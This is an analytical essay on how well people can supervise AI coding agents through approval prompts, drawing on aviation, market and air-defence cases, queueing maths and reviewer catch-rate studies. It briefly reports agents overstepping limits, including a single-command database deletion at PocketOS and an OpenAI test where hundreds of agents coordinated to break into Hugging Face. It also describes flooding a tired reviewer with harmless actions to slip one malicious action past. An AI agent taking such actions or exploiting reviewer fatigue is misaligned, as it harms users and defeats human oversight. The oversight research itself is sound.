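If an agent stops 100 times during a job to ask for approval and each answer takes two minutes, the job takes 200 minutes longer. That would add just over 1 per cent to an 11-day run, while a single two-minute approval would add almost half to the length of an average 4.3-minute coding request. If each answer took 20.6 minutes, the 100 approvals would add more than 34 hours, or more still if requests from other agents were already in the queue. The delay may be enough to make people stop requiring approval, but it does no damage in itself.

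If an agent acts every two seconds and keeps going while a person takes five minutes to respond, it will take 150 actions in that time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about one of the 150 actions would be irreversible. The estimate relies on Claude's reading of individual actions. The share would presumably be much higher for an agent in charge of deleting old databases.

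A single action can do damage before anyone has time to step in. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and was one command, so there were no smaller steps for anyone to interrupt. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how founder Jer Crane had to rebuild records from payment data, calendars and email until the hosting company restored the data.

Pausing the agent solves this problem if the only danger comes from the agent's own actions. If it stops as soon as it sends its question, a five-minute wait that could have allowed damage only causes a delay. Ways of undoing an action or carrying it out in stages can also give people more time. But a pause doesn't help when the danger comes from elsewhere. Two aircraft on a collision course keep flying, an incoming missile keeps approaching, and a falling market keeps falling unless the exchange closes it. Somebody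 or something then has to act before the deadline, and in some emergencies stopping is itself harmful.

Long before software agents existed, aviation, finance and air defence needed some responses faster than people could give them, and each field automated different parts of the response.

### Aircraft on a collision course

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and warns the crew if one comes too close. If the danger grows, it tells the crew to climb or descend, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one goes up and the other down. TCAS detects the threat, assesses it and chooses the response, but on most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2011 introduction to the system, the instruction comes roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and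 the design assumes pilots start to respond within five seconds.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report describes a single controller in Zurich covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe recognised the conflict about two minutes before the collision and decided to step in, but they had no way to act because they could not reach Zurich by telephone.

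The Zurich controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller could not see what instructions TCAS had given the crews. If he had said nothing, both crews would probably have followed TCAS and avoided the collision. The simple model of an agent waiting for an answer leaves out the possibility that a late human decision is worse than none, as it was here. The investigators also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on using TCAS. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if the controller, who is normally in charge, says the opposite.

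### Markets

Unlike an air traffic controller, an exchange can stop everything. On 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report that September by the US securities and futures regulators, the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs raised that volume by buying and reselling the contracts among themselves, so the selling program sold faster.

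Shortly after 2:45 that afternoon, the price fell by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the halt seems to have helped mainly by interrupting the programs and giving buyers a chance to return. Many individual shares had no such halt, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Staff at the exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled these trades. Regulators then introduced automatic five-minute pauses for individual shares, and later replaced them with limits on how far a price can move before trading pauses. In both versions the software only stops trading, and traders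 decide what to buy or sell when it resumes.

A halt by one participant can have a different effect from a halt by the exchange. Many firms' own trading systems paused on 6 May to protect the firms from losses, and the regulators found that this left fewer buyers for everyone else.

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, had no effective automatic stop of its own when its trading software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which new orders accidentally switched on. The function sent orders to the market without registering that customers' requests had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It eventually lost more than $460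 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's staff were at work, knew the system and had every reason to hurry. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't review them. Once the trouble was obvious, they still had to find its cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. If the system had automatically blocked further orders once the firm's total position reached a limit, nobody would have had to find the cause first. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading.

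### Air defence

The crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The US Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them and recommends which to shoot at. In automatic mode it can also launch its own missiles unless the crew stops it. The crew can't reverse a mistaken launch after a review, the way an exchange can cancel trades after a trading halt.

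On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's electronic identification signal had apparently failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence. They made the final decision themselves, but they based it on a wrong classification that they had little time or information to check. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

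In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. The board thought this design might suit a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, which flew some 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, though this also takes more time.

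The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, tries to limit where machines may act faster than people can. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". New autonomous weapons normally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, including those that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from attacks too sudden or too numerous for a slower response. These systems may choose and engage targets themselves, but only objects such as missiles, and an operator must supervise the system and be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

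If an attack is too fast for the operator to approve each shot, she will often also be too late to stop the first wrong one. She has a better chance of stopping the second, provided she can tell from her screen that the first was a mistake.

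## How many agents can one person supervise?

An engineer can be awake, at her desk and quick to decide, and still answer too late because she is busy with another agent. Robotics researchers ran into this problem when they wanted one person to control several machines. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle effectively.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, NT, which is how long a user can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If each interaction with a robot takes a time IT, then

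fan-out = NT/IT + 1

In the formula NT/IT + 1, neglect time (NT) divided by interaction time (IT) is the number of other robots the user has time to attend to while one robot works alone, and the 1 is that robot. Neglect time here starts when the interaction ends. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a robot's "activity time" instead, so a time measured for one formula may not fit the other.

Suppose a software agent works unattended for 19 minutes and 10 seconds and then needs 50 seconds of the engineer's time. The formula gives a fan-out of 24 (1,150/50 + 1). To reach it, she would have to work without a break, and each agent would have to need her at the exact moment she finished with the previous one.

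Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots. The user has to choose which robot to help next, find out what situation it is in, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. But they thought the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were, was probably the need to relearn each robot's situation. An engineer supervising 24 agents in turn would make 23 decisions about other agents before returning to each one.

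Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for attention, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones, with three people assigned to each of four versions of the software. The versions ranged from a plain table of schedules to a system that armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36 to 67 per cent in the busier sessions, depending on the version.

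Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a drone queueing behind another, and made up 72 per cent of all waiting time in the busier sessions. Even the version that fired automatically lost 36 per cent of its estimated fan-out. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that already needed help.

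With only three people per version, the exact percentages are very uncertain. If the same reductions applied to software agents, the engineer's limit of 24 would fall to between 8 and 15. Approval requests should help, because an agent that asks is easier to notice than a drone circling in the wrong place. But an agent confidently making a mistake may not ask. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can oversee perhaps fewer than ten agents, though he gives no calculation.

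### Approvals as a queue

Agents don't take turns to ask. If requests arrive at random and the time each review takes also varies at random, the mean time from a request to its answer is

s/(1 − ρ)

where s is the mean review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. A new request finds ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it on average, including the one the engineer is reading. Each of those takes s, and then the new request takes s as well.

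If 20 agents each send three requests an hour, the supervisor receives 60 requests an hour. At 50 seconds each, reviewing them takes 50 minutes of every hour, so ρ is 0.83. On average, a new request has five others ahead of it and is answered after five minutes. The table shows the results for other numbers of agents.

| Agents | Share of reviewer's time in use | Mean time to an answer | Answers within five minutes |
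|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 1.4 minutes | 97% |
| 16 | 67% | 2.5 minutes | 86% |
| 20 | 83% | 5 minutes | 63% |
| 22 | 92% | 10 minutes | 39% |
| 23 | 96% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 24 | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

Going from 20 agents to 23 adds 15 per cent to the work and makes the average answer take four times as long. With 24, the engineer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing. The fan-out formula gave 24, so it is a poor guide to how many agents she should have.

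A shortage of review capacity therefore causes delays, which lower p, the probability of a timely answer. With 23 agents, the engineer works almost constantly, but an agent that acts after five minutes of silence will usually act before she reaches its request, unless expired requests drop out of her queue. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, she should have at most 16 agents.

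The calculation assumes that agents keep asking at the same rate however long they wait, perhaps because they switch to other tasks. If every agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents, but 48 such agents would each wait about 21 minutes per answer and spend more than half their time idle. The engineer would still answer only 72 requests an hour, so most of the benefit of the extra agents would be lost.

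### When copies ask at the same moment

The formula also assumes that agents request help independently of one another. This is doubtful for twenty copies of the same model working under the same instructions. If a password expires or somebody renames a shared table, every copy that depends on it may get stuck within seconds. Because the copies have the same training, they will probably also make the same decision about whether to ask for help.

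Suppose the twenty copies each ask once an hour, all at the same moment. The reviews take only 28 per cent of the engineer's time. If the requests arrived independently, the average answer would take 69 seconds. When they arrive together, it takes 8 minutes and 45 seconds, and the last copy waits almost 17 minutes. A manager looking at the hourly workload would think the engineer had plenty of spare time.

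Something similar happened to the drone operators who used the version with schedule suggestions. In their busier sessions, most of the queueing came from a few large queues that formed late in the mission, when several drones needed difficult new plans.

The engineer could answer all twenty copies with one decision, which is efficient if they are all asking the same thing. But if nineteen ask to delete idle databases and the twentieth asks to delete a database that the billing job reads, a single approval deletes that one too. Agreement among the copies is also weak evidence that they are right, because they may all be making the same mistake.

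Copies of a model can also go wrong together without asking anybody. Davenport describes an OpenAI test in which about 700 of 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work individually, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These agents had found a way to exchange messages, so their common training may not be the only reason they behaved alike.

### More reviewers, specialists and priorities

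For twenty agents that ask independently, a second engineer sharing the same queue would cut the average response time from five minutes to about one. The company would then be paying two people who each spend 42 per cent of their time on reviews. Their spare time would keep responses fast, though they could fill some of it with work they can drop at once. Each engineer would also see only half of the requests, so both might miss that two agents were about to change the same table.

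The company could instead have one engineer review all database work and the other review the rest. If each covers ten agents and reviews still take 50 seconds, the average answer takes 86 seconds, compared with 60 for the shared queue, because one engineer can be idle while the other has a backlog. But a specialist spends less time working out the context. If specialising brings the average review below about 40 seconds, answers come sooner than from the shared queue. The database specialist is also more likely to remember the quarterly billing job. When she is ill, though, the other engineer has to cover all twenty agents while knowing little about half of them.

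Ranking requests by urgency needs no extra staff. Suppose one request in ten is urgent and goes to the front of the queue, without interrupting a review already in progress. With one engineer and twenty agents, urgent requests wait about 1.6 minutes on average, and the others wait 5.4 minutes instead of 5. That is a very good trade if the ranking is right. If it is wrong, a dangerous request waits behind harmless ones, and if every agent marks its own requests as urgent, the ranking has no effect.

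Olsen and Goodrich illustrate similar choices with a guard who watches security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard doesn't have to choose, but may miss a fast intruder. A guard who chooses from all the pictures may choose better, but spends effort searching. Software can pick the cameras with the most movement, but in a storm it will keep showing the guard waving trees. They also describe software that keeps putting a robot with a broken wheel at the top of the user's list because the robot is making no progress, when the user would do better to abandon it.

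The engineer could also clear the queue by spending less time on each request. If she averages 25 seconds, twenty agents take up only 42 per cent of her time and get an answer in 43 seconds, but she is likely to miss more of the harmful requests.

### The fleets of 2026

Some fleets are now far too large for anyone to supervise in this way. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a solution to the question of whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and in that time they exchanged 2.7 million messages, or between eight and nine a second.

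If each of the 10,000 agents had asked for approval three times an hour, OpenAI would have needed at least 417 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 600 if none of them was busy more than 70 per cent of the time. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,000 working years to read everything the agents wrote on this problem, roughly 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

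OpenAI describes researchers steering groups of agents instead of individual ones. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question, including opposite ones, and encouraged them to try different approaches. When the agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The researchers therefore made fairly few decisions, each affecting a great many agents.

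Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision. OpenAI had the proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to follow how the agents found it. But a correct proof doesn't show that the agents behaved well while looking for it, so OpenAI also relied on monitoring and isolation, and the agents read from a stored copy of the internet.

Ordinary office work rarely has a check as good as Lean. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The paper concludes that human attention now limits what the agents can do.

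Employees have responded by using agents to help manage agents. According to *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026), the share of Anthropic's agent sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. Meta-work also includes writing standing instructions, building monitoring tools and checking output, so the share spent on managing agents alone must be smaller.

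Accounts of the same study differ on how much time agents spend waiting for people. Dominguez (2026) writes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that an agent is idle for 80 per cent of an interactive session because it is waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that waiting for human input causes 80 per cent of delays, not that it takes up 80 per cent of session time. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits Dominguez's version better.

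Neely points out that measuring idle time by the clock counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a company can greatly increase its output without an obvious loss of quality. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. The paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

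This is evidence against the view that quality must collapse once people can't keep up, but it doesn't show that people did keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

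The company's queue roughly matched the arithmetic. Before the increase, 90% of changes that received a human review with comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in commenting across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. For changes made without AI, the figure was 46 per cent. Another person reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of the changes made by people the study calls "fleet operators". That share was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so agents can't explain all of the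 gap between fleet operators and other developers.

A steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden rise in mistakes that people notice and undo. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes more often. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so it seems they were just busier.

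Several explanations would fit these results. The AI reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, the AI-written code may have needed less correction, or the earlier human reviews may never have prevented many reverts. Faulty changes may also remain in use because nobody has found the faults. He et al. acknowledge that reverts do not measure defects, incidents or whether code is becoming harder to maintain.

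Reverts are a particularly weak measure of the harm that approval gates are supposed to prevent. A developer can restore the old version of a program in minutes, but that doesn't recover customer records the faulty version has already deleted.

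## Do people who approve agents' actions catch the dangerous ones?

Reverts count only the mistakes that somebody notices afterwards. To measure the catch rate k, the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop beforehand, researchers have to show reviewers actions already known to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment, and the 13.6 per cent catch rate in the database calculations comes from it.

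### One dangerous command each

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, where the agent regularly asked them for permission to run commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a guardrail in which a classifier model, instead of the user, decides whether each action is acceptable.

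The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Neither the person nor the classifier caught 110 of the dangerous commands. A company that ran a command only when both accepted it would have stopped the other 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

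The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 14.6 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. In real work, a reviewer would also have to read many harmless prompts to find the dangerous ones. If one command in a thousand were dangerous (an invented rate), she would read about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command she caught that the classifier missed. As Willison points out, the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

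Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the database example, where a perfect reviewer saves $500 a request on average, that drop would reduce the value of asking from $85 to $25 a request.

The 17 per cent catch rate is arguably more worrying than the decline. People who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so tiredness can't be the main reason for the misses.

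### What users do with permission prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless. But when Claude presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may often do so because they prefer another approach rather than for safety reasons, but they have to read the plan to decide that.

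Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. How often people catch dangerous actions when they read the prompts hardly matters for these users, because they never see most of them.

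Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it, with serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scoring at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under the classifier.

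This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned the sessions at random, and users may have chosen a mode to suit the work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flagged. If 20 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, they would make up 6.3 per cent of 317 flagged sessions but only 2.4 per cent of 833, so flagging more harmless sessions under the classifier could produce the whole gap. Some harmful actions under manual approval may also never have reached a person, because the user's own rules let them through, whereas the classifier's mode sets aside the broadest of those rules.

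### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results a week before making it the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an obvious interest in the outcome. The testers were also working outside their own projects and had little to lose. A developer whose own work was at risk would presumably read more carefully, and she would know which files mattered. But the testers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. Developers in their own projects could easily do much better than the testers' 13.6 per cent, but they seem unlikely to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands, as they would have to do to match the classifier.

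Each tester saw one planted command. This gives a fairly precise average, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, but doesn't show whether everyone catches a few dangerous commands or a few careful people catch nearly all of them. A company that could identify those careful people would benefit from having them handle the approvals. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is also open to question unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

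The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest to recognise. In real sessions it is often harder to tell whether the user has agreed to an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people may catch some ambiguous cases that the classifier would miss.

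The published results also omit the testers' false-block rate, f. In everyday use, people reject only 3 per cent of all prompts, so they can't be blocking many good commands. If f were 3 per cent in the database example, a reviewer who caught 13.6 per cent of harmful deletions would still be worth about $40 a request when asking was free, so even a poor reviewer can be better than none if her time has no other use.

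Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system, conditions very different from approving the fiftieth prompt in somebody else's project. But the advice leaves the most serious decisions to a kind of review that the experiment didn't test.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

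*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how, in 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory experiments, people watched or listened for occasional signals and detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

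Psychologists still disagree about why tired observers miss signals. An observer may become worse at telling signals from other events (a loss of sensitivity), become more reluctant to report a signal (a shift in criterion), or stop looking for a while.

These explanations predict different patterns of error. Suppose a fresh reviewer blocks 17 per cent of dangerous commands and 3 per cent of safe ones, and later blocks only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. If she has only become more reluctant to object, the standard statistical model predicts that she will now block about 0.5 per cent of the safe ones. If she has become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones but is no more reluctant to object, she will still block 3 per cent. Planting dangerous commands and recording both rates would help a company decide whether to make refusing easier or the dangerous commands easier to recognise.

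People probably miss more dangerous commands because such commands are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a larger disk. When larger disks were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms.

Unlike a radar screen, an approval prompt stops the work until the developer clicks, so she can hardly miss it, but she can click without reading it. A similar problem arose in control rooms. Managers made operators keep written logs to hold their attention, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

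Watchkeeping research explains why reviewers get worse, but automation bias may also make them do badly from the start. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define this as a tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than is justified. A reviewer with automation bias treats the agent's proposal as evidence that the command is safe. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that has been right fifty times will probably be right again. But the approval gate exists to catch the exceptions, and a reviewer who relies on the agent's record can't do that. She might rely on that record even more if she knew that a classifier had already accepted the command, in which case the 6 extra catches in the experiment would overstate what she adds.

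### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch for failures. She argued that people can't watch effectively for unlikely abnormalities, because their attention to a source on which little happens lasts only about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

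A second difficulty would remain even if the operator never got tired. A company installs automatic control because it works better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. The computer may use more information and decide faster than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge calls checking it "an impossible task", because the operator has no sound basis for even that judgement.

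People also lose the skills they need to take over. Before automation, operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when an alarm sounds, and the situation is usually abnormal, so handling it takes more skill than routine operation. Rarely used knowledge also becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants worked because their monitors had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire the same skills. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has only ever approved an agent's commands may miss a threat to the quarterly billing job's database that the engineer who wrote the job might recognise.

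Her remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she says a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

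### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems are worse with AI agents, because using an agent erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. Someone who hands over the difficult parts of a task gets less practice at gathering evidence and questioning assumptions. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

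They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and may count approvals as successes. A tired reviewer approves whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, so training on her approvals would produce more proposals like that, even if nobody intended it, and the next tired reviewer would approve them even faster. This is still a hypothesis about agents, but a plausible one, because researchers have found that people prefer chatbots that flatter them.

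The proposed remedies fall into six groups, and Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of which might help most. Watchkeeping research offers good support for enforced breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks. In one early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. But if breaks only kept reviewers as alert as they were at the start, Anthropic's testers would still have caught just 17 per cent of the dangerous actions.

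Changing what people have to decide seems more promising. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people only about decisions that need human judgement, having software check whatever it can beforehand, and presenting related actions together. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with larger proposals, though a reviewer who reads only the plan can still miss a dangerous command. For important decisions, the system could also require reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them what assumption their approval rests on. People tend to dislike such interruptions, and would probably answer carelessly if they were asked fifty times a day.

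Organisations could also have overseers regularly do the work without AI to keep their skills, and have somebody who doesn't benefit from the agent's output review it. Managers could drop targets that reward volume, such as the one the software company set when it told its engineers to double their pull requests.

A company can also monitor how well its reviewers are doing. If review times fall while the approval rate holds steady, that is a warning sign, though the agent may have improved. Planted errors, called canaries, test reviewers more directly. The dangerous command Anthropic planted was one. A company that planted a few canaries each month could measure k for its own reviewers instead of relying on a study of people outside the company. It could also give a reviewer a break or more training when she missed one.

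Bainbridge thought it a mistake to keep operators alert by deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Some distrust is useful at an approval gate, but too much would lead reviewers to block more good commands. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that employers could use the monitoring as surveillance and that reviewers might learn to look only for the planted errors.

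Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents differs from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. In Anthropic's usage data, the share of users with rules that bypass prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which means many people were adapting by reviewing less.

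### When more review makes a system less safe

A guardrail that sends a person every doubtful action may use up their attention before a dangerous one arrives. Long queues delay answers, but depleted attention makes them worse even when they arrive on time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect with 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan judged 83 of the actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

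A guardrail gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise passes the decision to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is 80 per cent reliable at 35 reviews and reaches the minimum at 65.

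With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer tires sooner. The table shows the escalation rate (the share of actions sent to the reviewer) that lets the fewest dangerous actions through, and compares it with reviewing everything.

| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
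|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a person to review one more action can let through more dangerous actions than it stops. Suppose a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of dangerous actions is sent an action with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Her review prevents 0.04 dangerous actions on average (0.8 × 0.05). Suppose it also lowers her reliability in later reviews by 2 percentage points, until her reliability reaches its minimum. If five dangerous actions are still to come before then, the extra review lets through another 0.1 of them on average (5 × 0.02), so it would be safer for the guardrail not to request it.

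An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions if the guardrail sends 88 per cent of routine actions for review. If the guardrail sends 26 per cent, the attack never succeeds until there are about 100 harmless actions, provided the guardrail still sends the malicious action for review.

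Turan's study had no human participants. It assumed the fatigue curve, and Turan says that the results follow from that assumption. A fresh reviewer in the model makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 17 per cent early on, less than even the model's most exhausted reviewer. The relative decline is more realistic, since the testers lost about 70 per cent of their initial catch rate and Turan's reviewer can lose at most 80 per cent. It therefore seems plausible that unnecessary requests make real reviewers less safe, but the best escalation rates in the table are not a guide to how many requests a company should send.

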